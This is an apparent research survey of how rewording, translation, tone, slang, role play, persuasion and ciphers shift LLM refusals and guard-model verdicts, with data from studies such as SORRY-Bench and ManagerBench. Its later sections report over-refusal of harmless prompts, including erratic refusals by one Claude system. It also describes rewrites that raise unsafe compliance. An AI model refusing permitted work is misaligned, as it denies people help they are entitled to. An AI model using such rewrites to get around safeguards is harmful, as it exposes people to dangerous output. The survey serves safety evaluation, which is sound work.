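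Flips fell by 58% on average, and accuracy held or improved in all but one model, where it dropped by 0.1 points. A simpler version that used the mean as its target often produced even fewer flips, but it did so by pushing scores towards "safe", and accuracy fell. Consistency does not guarantee accuracy, since a guard that called everything safe would never flip. After training, ShieldGemma was much more consistent but still wrong about half the time.

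The flip rates in the table look more alarming than they should, because the average gives each group equal weight. Before training, under 1% of the confidently safe responses flipped. One model's rate was 0.06%, so that group must have had more than 1,500 responses. The other groups had rates such as 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests they were small.

Some flips may also have been justified because the paraphrase changed the meaning of the request. A model checked the paraphrases, but on sentence pairs that people had rated, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning, although stricter settings improved this. One paraphrase it accepted changed "Don't let anyone in" to "Prevent any unauthorized access", which would still let authorized people in.

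Pinneri and Louizos also tested styles that were absent from the training data, including legal jargon and pirate talk. The flip rate among confidently unsafe responses fell in all six models. Among confidently safe responses, it fell in three models and rose in the other three, including from 19% to 27% in the larger Granite Guardian. The benefit was less reliable on unfamiliar styles, as we would expect from a coverage gap.

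### Refusal inside the model

Researchers can also look at a model's internal calculations. As a model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers, its *hidden state*. To find the pattern connected with refusal, researchers average the hidden states for prompts the model refuses and subtract the average for prompts it answers:

refusal direction = mean(refused) − mean(answered).

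Adding this direction to the hidden states makes the model refuse more often, and removing it has the opposite effect.

Zhang and colleagues built a similar direction from words. They appended 24 harmful words to 96 prompts, paired each harmful word with a neutral one of about the same length, such as "illegal" with "compass", and compared the hidden states just before the response. Different harmful words changed the hidden state in much the same way. In the model they studied most closely, the part of the change shared by all prompts and words was twice as large as the part that depended on the word.

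Adding this shared direction to unaltered prompts raised refusals by 4 to 39 points across the eight models, while random directions of the same size changed them by at most 2 points. So wording shifts the internal signal for refusal, and a single word can shift it enough to change whether the model refuses. Zhang and colleagues ranked words by their effect on each model, and the rankings agreed only moderately, though 60 words were in the top 1% for every model.

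*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. But adding any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused.

Studies across languages test whether this signal persists when the wording changes completely. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) took a refusal direction from English prompts and removed it while models responded to harmful prompts in other languages. It repeated the test with directions from three other languages. The directions transferred almost perfectly among languages in which the models had learned to refuse.

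*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and found that refusal directions transfer between languages to varying degrees. Directions worked broadly if they came from languages in which the model refuses at least sometimes, but those from languages in which its safety training had largely failed did not reliably change refusals in any language. The model may have no usable refusal signal in those languages.

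### Poor understanding

A model can't refuse a request for being harmful if it doesn't detect the harm. To find out how often this happens, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that represents harmfulness separately from refusal. They found it at the last token of the user's request, while the refusal signal appears slightly later, just before the response begins.

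To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things, researchers followed harmless requests with a question, such as whether the request could cause harm. The correct answer was "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No". The refusal direction seems to promote refusals without changing the model's assessment of harm.

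Zhao and colleagues then examined cases where the models responded wrongly. The table shows how often the hidden state at the end of the request still indicated the correct assessment.

| Case | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request, refused | 100% | 79% | 92% |
| Plain harmful request, answered | 94% | 59% | 55% |
| Persuasive rewrite of a harmful request, answered | 42% | 65% | 75% |

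Misunderstanding was rarely the reason the models refused harmless requests, which supports the idea of telltale words. The results were mixed for the harmful requests they answered. Llama 2 nearly always recognized the harm in plain requests, but it missed the harm in more than half of the persuasive rewrites it answered. Poor understanding may therefore explain a good share of those failures, though the persuasive text may also have made some requests seem less harmful.

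Such readings may be unreliable. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognise harmful requests from a model's hidden states. The classifiers were over 98% accurate on data like their training data, but only 0% to 43% accurate on requests from HarmBench and AdvBench. Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of requests with harmless content but kept the sentence structure, and the classifiers still labelled most of these requests harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The classifiers had mostly learned the style of harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues have stronger evidence because changing the harmfulness direction changed the models' answers, but the percentages in their table could still partly reflect style.

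Safety failures in less common languages may have little to do with understanding. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) calculated a harmfulness direction for each language and used it to test whether a model registers harm and whether strengthening that signal changes refusals. It attributes the failures to what the model does with the signal. *LSR* (2026) instead proposes that these languages lie far from the model's internal representation of refusal, an explanation it calls Refusal Centroid Drift.

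The usefulness of the answers should be another test, since a model that doesn't understand a request is unlikely to answer it well. When Zhang and colleagues replaced words, refusals fell much more than harmful content rose, which fits a failure to understand. But a milder word might also lead a model that does understand to give a milder answer. The test also doesn't work for filters. If a small guard model doesn't understand a wording that a much larger chatbot does, the harmful answer gets through and is just as useful.

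### A competing task

Some rewrites add an instruction to the original request, such as to use a particular format or style. Following that instruction may conflict with refusing, even if the wording is common.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) studies this with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Multiple-choice questions aren't rare, but the model has to answer with a letter, and refusal isn't one of the options. In two models, the study compares the hidden states for these questions and for open-ended prompts with the refusal direction. It concludes that requiring a letter suppresses refusal.

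Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they appended a word naming a writing style to harmful requests. Refusals fell by 19 points, and the models answered in that style. Words meant to suggest a legitimate purpose, such as education or professional work, had no clear effect. The style words gave the model an extra task, but they also moved its hidden state away from refusal, so the drop in refusals could come from the words themselves rather than the task.

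If competing tasks were the whole explanation, rewording alone should have little effect. Consistent with this, Zhou and colleagues found that plain paraphrasing changed the refusal rate by between −2.4 and +1.6 points across five models. But an ordinary paraphrase is not a rare phrasing. Translating the same requests into Chinese, which adds no obvious task, lowered refusals in all five models, by 2 to 13 points.

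Guard models are a useful comparison because their only task is to label text. Before extra training, the guards that Pinneri and Louizos tested changed their labels for under 1% of confidently safe responses with ordinary paraphrases, but for 6% to 49% with paraphrases in unusual styles such as pirate talk. Unusual wording therefore affects guards even without a competing task, although some of the stylised versions may have changed the meaning.

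### Where the explanations overlap

Researchers have not clearly separated the effect of telltale words from the effect of coverage gaps. A rare phrasing usually lacks the telltale words and is also unlike the safety training data, so both explanations predict fewer refusals. To separate them, a researcher could write each request in a common and a rare wording, each with and without the telltale word. The mould question, for example, could be written in standard English and in Scots, each with "kill" or "remove". The two versions with "kill" should get similar refusal rates if the word matters most, and the two Scots versions should if coverage matters most. Zhang and colleagues tested only changing the word within ordinary English.

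Coverage gaps and competing tasks are also hard to tell apart. *Jailbroken* lists requests for unusual output formats as examples of mismatched generalization, but a required format is also a competing task. Even if training on rewrites works, it doesn't identify the cause, because the training could fill a gap in coverage, weaken the link between certain words and refusal, or teach the model to refuse even when a prompt demands a particular format.

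The cause affects which phrasings a benchmark needs. If telltale words are the main cause, a common synonym could reveal the problem, and the benchmark would have little need for rare wordings. If coverage is the cause, the benchmark needs phrasings that are rare in the safety training data, which may be common among users. If competing tasks are the cause, a benchmark that adds rare wordings but no new tasks will miss most of the failures.

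Most of the internal evidence comes from small open models. The largest that Zhang and colleagues tested had 27 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues used three older models with 7 or 8 billion. Outside researchers can't inspect a commercial chatbot's hidden states, so they have to distinguish between the explanations with behavioural tests, such as sending it rewrites and recording its refusals.

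## What happens when only the wording changes?

Rewording a set of harmful requests often barely changes a model's average unsafe compliance rate, but it changes which requests get an unsafe answer. The model may refuse one request in its canonical phrasing but answer a rewrite of it, and do the opposite with another. Zhou and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. They sent each request to five models in five wordings and checked how much of the variation was due to chance.

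### Five wordings of 370 requests

Zhou and colleagues took 370 distinct seeds on physical harm, computer misuse, fraud and violence from HarmBench and AdvBench. They used the canonical phrasing of each seed and four rewrites of it. The table shows how they made the rewrites, with invented examples based on the shirt question.

| Wording | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | Copied from the benchmark | How do I get red wine out of a white shirt? |
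| Paraphrase | Machine translation into a distant language and back | How can I remove red wine from a white shirt? |
| Chinese | Machine translation | 如何去除白衬衫上的红酒？ |
| Mixed | Noun phrases in Chinese, the rest in English | How do I get 红酒 out of 白衬衫? |
| Indirect | A language model turns the request into an indirect or hypothetical question | What would someone do about red wine on a white shirt? |

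Some earlier studies had the tested model translate or rephrase the request. A model may then look safe only because it is poor at rewriting. Models trained for safety also tend to refuse or distort harmful text when asked to reword it. Zhou and colleagues therefore prepared all the rewrites in advance and sent every model the same text. They used Google Translate for three of the rewrites and DeepSeek-V3 for the indirect questions.

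The five models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. All ran at temperature 0, which keeps random variation in the responses low, and could write at most 256 tokens per response. Claude judged all 9,250 responses. Its developer, Anthropic, made none of the five models.

### Small changes in the average

This table shows the unsafe compliance rate for each wording, in percent.

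| Model | Canonical | Paraphrase | Chinese | Mixed | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 7.3 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.3 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 6.8 |

Testing four rewrites on five models gives 20 comparisons with the canonical phrasing. The rate fell in 11 of them, rose in seven and stayed the same in two. No single rewrite was the most dangerous for every model.

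Zhou and colleagues used McNemar's test to find out which differences were larger than chance would explain. The test uses only the seeds whose label changed. If the wording made no difference, these seeds would be equally likely to change in either direction. When GPT-4o-mini received the requests in Chinese, 24 seeds went from safe to unsafe and 2 went from unsafe to safe. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 95,000 tries.

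Six of the 20 differences tested were significant after correction for multiple tests. The rewrite made the model safer in five of those cases, and the exception was GPT-4o-mini's 5.9-point rise in Chinese.

Wording may still have had an effect in the other 14 comparisons. In the median comparison only 26 seeds changed label, and with so few the test reliably detects only a split of about 20 to 6 or wider. A 20-to-6 split is a change of about four points in the rate, so the test could easily miss smaller changes.

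Refusal rates also changed independently of unsafe compliance rates. In Chinese, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate fell from 71.4% to 58.6%, but its unsafe compliance rate also fell, by about half. A benchmark that counted every non-refusal as a failure would have scored the model as less safe. The 256-token limit may partly explain why both rates fell, because it could cut off an answer before the harmful part.

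### Different seeds fail under different wordings

The next table shows how many seeds got an unsafe answer under at least one of the five wordings. "Newly unsafe" seeds got a safe answer in the canonical phrasing but an unsafe one in at least one rewrite. All figures are percentages of the 370 seeds.

| Model | Canonical | Worst single wording | Union rate | Newly unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 9.2 |
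| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 | 27.8 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 | 6.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most striking case. Its unsafe compliance rate was lower on each of the four rewrites than on the canonical phrasing, yet together the rewrites nearly doubled the number of seeds with an unsafe answer.

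The union rate was 3.3 to 12.9 points higher than the rate for the worst single wording. Adding a wording can never lower a union rate, so the size of this gap is more informative than its existence. Failures under different wordings overlapped considerably. If they had been independent, the union rates would have been 26% to 58%. Even so, a single wording revealed on average only about half of the seeds that failed under at least one of the five.

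Zhou and colleagues also measured how often a model refused a seed in some wordings but not in others. This happened for 38.6% of the seeds with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.5% with DeepSeek-V3 and 15% to 18% with the two GPT models.

To measure how often seeds become newly unsafe by chance, the researchers sent the canonical phrasing of each seed five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. None of the 370 seeds became newly unsafe in either model, even though 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated responses differed in wording. The true rate is therefore probably no more than 1%. Changing the phrasing produced much higher rates, 9.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 6.2% for DeepSeek-V3.

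This is good evidence that the canonical phrasings reliably got safe answers. But the control did not repeat the rewrites, so some of the unsafe answers to them may have been one-off failures.

Test results can change even when the prompt stays the same, so researchers need to measure this noise floor for each system. Providers often process several users' requests together in a batch, and *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that this alone changed 0.51% of safety labels. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, it changed 0.14%.

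Rewording a prompt seems to affect scores much more than rerunning it. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and Wang (2026) examined tests of models that use software tools. Scores varied 11 to 58 times as much when the researchers reworded the prompt as when they ran the same prompt again.

### Limits of the experiment

The union rate is sensitive to errors by the judge. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 250 of the responses to check Claude's labels. The two judges gave the same label in 95.2% of cases, and one found 21 unsafe responses while the other found 19. These figures imply that both judges labeled only 14 of the same responses unsafe.

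Such disagreements can cancel out in an average, but they add up in a union rate because one wrong "unsafe" label is enough to count the seed as a failure. If the judge mislabelled 1% of safe responses at random, four rewrites would make almost 4% of safe seeds look newly unsafe. Agreement with the human annotator was better, but that check relied on one person's labels for just 185 responses.

The measured harmful rate also depends on the judge's instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one judge 12 versions of its instructions and had it label responses from six models. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the versions. Rewording the instructions without changing their structure moved the rate by an average of 10.8 percentage points across the six models. Zhou and colleagues used the same instructions for all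 responses, which makes their comparisons between wordings more trustworthy than their absolute rates.

Three of the four rewrites use Google Translate, so they may share its errors and tendencies. The fourth, indirect questions, did not use it and alone made 1.1% to 4.6% of seeds newly unsafe, depending on the model. Changes in meaning don't explain the result either, since excluding rewrites that lost the original intent lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's union rate only to 25.9%.

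The rewrites also weren't especially rare, except perhaps those that mixed two languages. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that wording matters than that rare wordings matter most.

All five models are older than today's leading ones, and they ran at temperature 0. Public chatbots usually allow more randomness, which could cause more failures with any wording. Zhou and colleagues expect the union rate to be higher under those conditions, but they did not test this.

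### Newer models

No published study seems to have repeated this design on models released in 2026. Some studies have tested newer models on several versions of a prompt, but the versions often differ in more than wording.

*RefusalBench* (2026) compares refusal rates for biology prompts in a baseline version and four other framings. Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate ranged from 94.4% to 100% across the framings, while Amazon Nova Pro's ranged from 0% to 86.7%. A framing can add context about who is asking or why, so these ranges may overstate the effect of wording alone. They still show that stability in one model is weak evidence of stability in another.

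A seemingly small edit can also change what the person is asking for. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) describes edits to 116 requests for help with scientific misconduct, tested on eight models. When a request to do something became a question about whether doing it was acceptable, the refusal rate rose from 52% to 88%.

The models still identified at least 94% of the edited requests as misconduct, but the edits changed the intent. Someone who asks "Is it all right to bleach a white shirt?" wants an opinion, while someone who asks how to bleach it wants instructions. The edited versions aren't rewrites in the sense used here, so the 36-point difference isn't an effect of wording alone.

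### Tests that found little effect

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, found that rewording in English had very little effect on most of the guard models they tested. These guards supervise *agents*, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or banking software. Before each step, the guard reads the user's request and the agent's work so far, then decides whether to block the step.

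The researchers used 1,220 steps labeled safe or unsafe, taken from tasks with 58 different user instructions. They reworded only the instruction, so the guard judged the same step each time, and any change in its verdict had to come from the wording or from chance.

The English versions contained typing errors, used different vocabulary, or were terse, casual, or long and polite. A person wrote a sixth version. As a placebo, the researchers also changed nothing but the spaces in the text. They subtracted the effect of the placebo from the effect of rewording:

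adjusted flip rate = verdicts changed by rewording − verdicts changed by the placebo.

TS-Guard, a guard built for agents, changed 5.9% of its verdicts on average across the six rewordings. But it also changed 4.5% when only the spaces differed, so its adjusted rate was 1.4 points. Two other specialised guards had higher adjusted rates, ShieldAgent with 3.5 points and AgentDoG with 1.8, but no general-purpose model did.

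One general model, gpt-oss-120b, changed 12.7% of its verdicts under the placebo. Without this control, a large amount of noise would have looked like an effect of wording.

This is a relatively trustworthy null result because Demirkiran and Ernstberger *pre-registered* the test. They recorded their hypothesis and main measure before testing any guard on a reworded instruction, so they could not choose a measure to suit the results. They later added several small models and two of the five languages in the translation test.

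Translation had a larger effect than English rewording. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average adjusted flip rate was 1.5 points in French and 4.4 in Amharic. ShieldAgent changed 12.1% of its verdicts in Swahili, compared with 1.6% under the placebo. The strongest commercial models' verdicts changed by about one point at most.

The errors also differed by guard size. Several guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters blocked more harmless steps, by up to 5 percentage points. The guards that missed significantly more attacks all had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the worst of them missed 7.4 points more.

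Even these larger effects were concentrated in a few instructions. When a user asked in Turkish for a highly rated hotel in Paris, TS-Guard blocked 92% of the steps, compared with 12% when the request was in English. Across all instructions, translation into Turkish changed 9.3% of TS-Guard's verdicts.

Another reason not to read too much into the stable results is that Gemini 3.8 Flash didn't seem to need the user's request. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request entirely, the model's verdicts on the original wording stayed the same in all 3,660 comparisons. The agent's own notes evidently contained everything it needed. A guard that doesn't use the request can't be sensitive to its wording, so the stable results don't establish that the model would recognise a harmful request in unfamiliar words.

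Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller test in *MANAGERBENCH*, a benchmark in which a model plays a manager who must choose between two options. One achieves a business goal but harms people, while the other avoids the harm but is worse for the business. To check whether wording mattered, they had GPT-4o paraphrase the goal and tested four models again.

Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmless option about 5 points more often after the goal was paraphrased. The rates for Qwen 3 8B, GPT-5 with low reasoning effort and Claude Sonnet 4 each changed by less than half a point. But paraphrasing only the goal left most of each long scenario unchanged. Simhi and colleagues also compared overall rates rather than counting the scenarios in which a model changed its choice.

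*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes a similar check on questions about whether to help a living being or save an object first. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 prompts, and two other models rejected any rewrite that changed the meaning. Four tested models showed no reliable shift in how often they put the living being first. Neither this study nor ManagerBench tests refusals directly, but both suggest that ordinary paraphrasing has little effect on average.

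### Why the average can stay the same

The results are compatible because averages and individual flips measure different things. With b and c defined as before and N seeds in total,

change in the unsafe compliance rate = (b − c) / N,

share of seeds that change label = (b + c) / N.

In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the median number of seeds that changed label was 26, or 7% of the total. The median change in the unsafe compliance rate, calculated from the table of rates above, was only 1.1 percentage points. For example, if 15 seeds became unsafe and 11 became safe, the results would roughly match both figures.

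The union rate grows with b and does not depend on c. If each of four rewrites makes a few different seeds unsafe, the union rate can rise a lot while the average stays level or falls. The average matters for someone who sends one wording and gives up after a refusal, but someone who keeps trying can use any wording that works.

ManagerBench's null result is based on averages, so many scenarios could have changed in opposite directions without affecting it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger counted individual flips, so their null result is stronger evidence of stability, but only for guards reading a user's instruction.

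Flips between refusal and compliance don't always cancel out. According to *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), Gemma-4-31B answered between 1.9% and 52.6% of the same requests, depending on how blunt the wording was. A change in bluntness alters every request in the same direction, so it can shift the average. This fits Golchin and Wetter's finding that removing telltale cues sharply raised unsafe compliance. Translation and ordinary paraphrasing don't systematically remove such cues, and their effects on different seed requests are more mixed.

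Studies outside safety have found mixed effects too. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) concludes that different kinds of small changes to a prompt, such as replacing spaces with tabs, act mostly like interchangeable sources of noise. If so, researchers can't expect to find one dangerous type of rewrite and test only that.

### Refusals of harmless requests

The same instability affects harmless requests. *XSTest* (2023) introduced a test suite of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to blow up a balloon. One version of Llama 2 answered that question, but an earlier version called it "not meaningful" and didn't answer. The paper attributes false refusals to "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to telltale words.

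Zhou and colleagues rewrote 250 safe XSTest prompts the same way as the harmful seeds. The table shows the share of these prompts that a model answered in the canonical phrasing but refused in at least one rewrite, alongside the earlier figures for harmful seeds.

| Model | Harmless prompts newly refused | Harmful seeds newly unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 7.0% |
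| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 6.2% |

So a canonical phrasing can understate both kinds of failure. But the two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the harmful and harmless prompts cover different subjects and the noise floor came only from the harmful ones. Some prompts may also have changed meaning. A machine translation could turn the question about the balloon into one about making it explode, and XSTest depends on this kind of double meaning.

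*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) introduces a larger collection called ParaGuard. The researchers took 2,000 seed prompts from three sets of prompts that look riskier than they are and generated five rewrites of each. Some rewrites changed the vocabulary or formality, while others made key words sound milder or more alarming.

The researchers kept a rewrite if its cosine similarity to the seed was at least 0.60 and its character overlap was at most 0.90. A group of safety classifiers also had to give it a risk score between 0.30 and 0.70. That range selects borderline prompts, which are useful for testing refusals, but some may not be entirely harmless. A similarity threshold of 0.60 is loose, so some rewrites may have a different intent from the seed.

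The final collection has about 10,700 prompts. Refusal rates ranged from 1.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 62.2% for Llama 2 13B. Anonto and colleagues wanted to know whether each refusal was consistent with the model's responses to similar prompts. For every refused prompt they found the five most similar prompts that the model had answered, and scored how differently the model processed each pair:

confusion score = 0.4 × difference in word representations + 0.1 × difference in predicted probabilities + 0.5 × difference in perplexity.

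The *confusion rate* is the share of refused prompts with an average score of at least 0.75. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but Mistral's confusion rate was 40.9% and Qwen's was 0.4%. Anonto and colleagues conclude that two models with the same refusal rate can differ greatly in how consistently they refuse.

The conclusion is plausible, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. The average confusion scores were 0.737 for Mistral 7B and 0.670 for Qwen 3 8B. The 0.75 threshold is just above the first and more than two standard deviations above the second, so a modest difference in scores becomes a hundredfold difference in rates. The five similar prompts also aren't necessarily rewrites of the same seed. A count of seeds that the model refused in one wording and answered in another would be easier to interpret.

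Anonto and colleagues identified refusals by searching for expressions such as "sorry" and "cannot", so a helpful answer that began "Sorry to hear about your shirt" would count as a refusal. Such errors can make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues tested seven models on six general benchmarks and traced much of the apparent sensitivity to rigid scoring methods of this kind.

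Newer models do better on the standard tests of over-refusal. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent 5,914 harmless prompts from public benchmarks to six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The classic over-refusal tests were "close to saturated", meaning the models had little room to improve. But each prompt appeared in its original wording, so a high score doesn't show that the models would also answer reworded versions.

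At least one recent system still refuses erratically. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 had to choose between a gamble and a certain outcome. In one version of this harmless task, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the certain outcome did. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, from the previous generation, never refused. The refusals came from a safety filter that gave no reason, so the researchers could not determine the cause.

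### Why a benchmark needs harmless rewrites too

A benchmark that uses unusual wording only for harmful requests rewards a model for refusing anything that looks odd. In an invented example, model A's response depends on what is being requested, while model B refuses almost everything that is worded unusually.

| Response to unusual wordings | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to harmful requests | 5% | 0% |
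| Refusals of harmless requests | 3% | 90% |

Judged only on harmful requests, model B beats model A with a perfect score. But most people who word their requests unusually want something harmless. If 100 out of 100,000 oddly worded requests are harmful, model B gives five fewer unsafe answers than model A but refuses about 87,000 more harmless requests. Model B would probably refuse to help someone who asks in Scots about a wine stain.

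ManagerBench contains a real example of a similar trade-off, although it doesn't involve rare wordings. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest for avoiding harm to people, at 95.9%. Simhi and colleagues also included scenarios in which pursuing the business goal was the sensible choice, because the only possible damage was to cheap, replaceable objects such as office furniture. Claude Sonnet 4 pursued the goal in only 12.9% of these scenarios. Its combined score was 22.7%, the second lowest of the eight systems tested.

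Adding only harmless rewrites would create the opposite problem by rewarding a model that answers anything worded unusually. A benchmark therefore needs both harmful and harmless rewrites, preferably in pairs that share a subject and a type of rewrite. Zhou and colleagues say they would need such pairs to show that rewording causes both kinds of failure to a similar extent.

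## How do unusual styles, dialects and languages affect safety?

Unusual styles and languages can change a model's unsafe compliance rate by tens of percentage points, whereas the ordinary paraphrases that Zhou and colleagues tested changed it by about five points at most. But many of the rewrites with the largest effects also add an argument or a task, so their effects can't be attributed to rare wording alone. A model can also look safe in some languages because it understands them too poorly to give a useful answer.

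### Twenty ways to change a request

In 2024, Xie and colleagues compared 20 ways of rewriting the requests in their benchmark, SORRY-Bench. The benchmark has 440 requests, ten on each of 44 topics, all phrased as commands. They rewrote every request in all 20 ways and sent the resulting 8,800 prompts to eight models. They counted a response as compliance if it contained substantial help, even if it opened with a warning or an apology.

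The models' compliance rates on the original commands ranged from 16% to 68%. The table shows how much the rewrites changed those rates, in percentage points.

| Change | Average over eight models | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Technical terms | +14 | +8 to +19 |
| Role play | +11 | −4 to +30 |
| Uncommon dialects | +5 | −4 to +14 |
| Misspellings | +3 | −2 to +12 |
| Slang | +1 | −11 to +12 |
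| Questions instead of commands | −4 | −13 to +2 |
| Persuasion (five techniques) | +38 | 0 to +67 |
| Chinese and French | +6 | −3 to +15 |
| Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi | +4 | −58 to +60 |
| Ciphers and codes (four kinds) | −33 | −68 to +16 |

Persuasion had by far the largest effect, but persuasive rewrites add reasons to comply, such as a logical argument or an expert's endorsement. The effect therefore can't be attributed to unusual wording alone.

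Technical terms are a better test of wording, and they were the only writing style that raised compliance in all eight models. The shirt question, for example, might become "How do I remove anthocyanin staining from a white cotton garment?" Such a rewrite can drop the everyday words that a model has learned to react to. It may also make the person sound like a professional, so even this style may change more than the wording.

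The average for the three Indian languages hides opposite effects across models. In Malayalam, Gemma 7B's compliance rate rose by 55 percentage points and Mistral 7B's fell by 58, while the average change across all eight models was almost zero. Mistral and two other models struggled with these languages, so they rarely gave any help, harmful or not. Gemma, GPT-3.5 and the two Llama 3 models understood enough to answer but refused much less often than in English. GPT-4o's rate stayed within four points of its English rate in all five languages. A model's unsafe compliance rate in a language may therefore rise as the model learns the language and fall again once it learns to refuse in it.

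Most models responded to ciphers with nonsense, which counted as refusal. GPT-4o could read more of the ciphers, and its compliance rate rose by 12 points for one of the four and 16 points for another.

These rewrites also make responses harder to judge. Some models repeated a translated request, and some answered a persuasive one with a list that looked helpful but wasn't. Xie and colleagues included such cases among the 7,040 responses they labelled by hand, and they trained their automated judge on part of that set. This is a better check than in most studies of rewording. But with 440 requests, a rate near 30% has a margin of error of about four points, so small changes in a single model's rate could be due to chance.

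The models in that comparison are now old, but Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) repeated all 20 changes on 17 systems in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. GPT-5.5 complied with 17.0% of the original requests and an average of 13.4% of the rewrites. The average is low partly because an answer to a coded request counted as compliance only if the model wrote it in the same code. Slang produced the highest compliance rate, 26.1%. Picking the highest of 20 results exaggerates an effect, but a nine-point rise on 440 requests is probably too large to be chance alone. Slang had also raised GPT-4o's rate by 12 points in 2024, though it made Mistral 7B safer.

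A model may only partly understand slang. *Far Out* (2026), a study of Australian and Indian slang, tested models on filling in missing slang phrases, and native speakers then examined the best model's worst errors. The study reports that the model often captured some of the meaning and tone but missed the expression that people in the region would use. Such partial understanding might explain why a model would answer a harmful request in slang without noticing the harm, although the study did not test refusals.

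### Emotional and social tone

In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) tested whether a model's safety depends on the tone of a request. They took 512 prompts from three collections, including HarmBench, and rewrote each in 11 tones. A fearful version of the shirt question might be "I'm panicking about the red wine on this white shirt, how do I get it out?" They made one set of rewrites with fixed templates and another with GPT-4.1, which they instructed to keep the meaning. GPT-4.1 also judged the responses from 16 models.

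According to Panda and Rai, tone raised unsafe compliance by up to 57 points. On the HarmBench requests, the average rate was 10.4% for the neutral wording and 36.1% for GPT-4.1's rewrites. The rates for individual tones on the same requests are much lower. The next table shows these rates and how many answers were newly unsafe compared with the neutral wording.

| Tone | Unsafe answers | Newly unsafe |
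|---|---|---|
| Curious | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| Fearful | 13.2% | 9.7% |
| Compassionate | 12.2% | 8.7% |
| Sad | 9.8% | 6.3% |
| Polite | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| Flattering | 7.3% | 3.0% |
| Desperate | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| Angry | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| Threatening | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Scolding | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| Passive-aggressive | 2.3% | 1.2% |

Eight of the 11 tones have a lower rate than the neutral wording. The most likely explanation for the higher 36.1% figure is that it counts a request as a failure if any of the 11 tones got an unsafe answer, even though Panda and Rai define their measure as unsafe answers divided by prompts. The rewrites would then have had 11 chances to get an unsafe answer and the neutral wording only one, which would explain much of the difference.

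The count of newly unsafe answers is more informative than the change in the overall unsafe rate. That rate rose from 10.4% in the neutral wording to 13.2% in the fearful tone. But 9.7% of answers were unsafe only in the fearful tone, 6.9% were unsafe only in the neutral wording, and 3.5% were unsafe in both. The fearful tone therefore changed the outcome for about one request in six, though some of that may be noise, because the study reports no repeat runs of the neutral prompts.

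Requests in a warm or vulnerable tone got more unsafe answers than hostile ones. Every tone had the same number of attempts, so that can't explain the difference. Part of it might be that changing the tone sometimes changes the intent. For example, a curious rewrite can turn a request for instructions into a question about how something works, which a model may reasonably answer.

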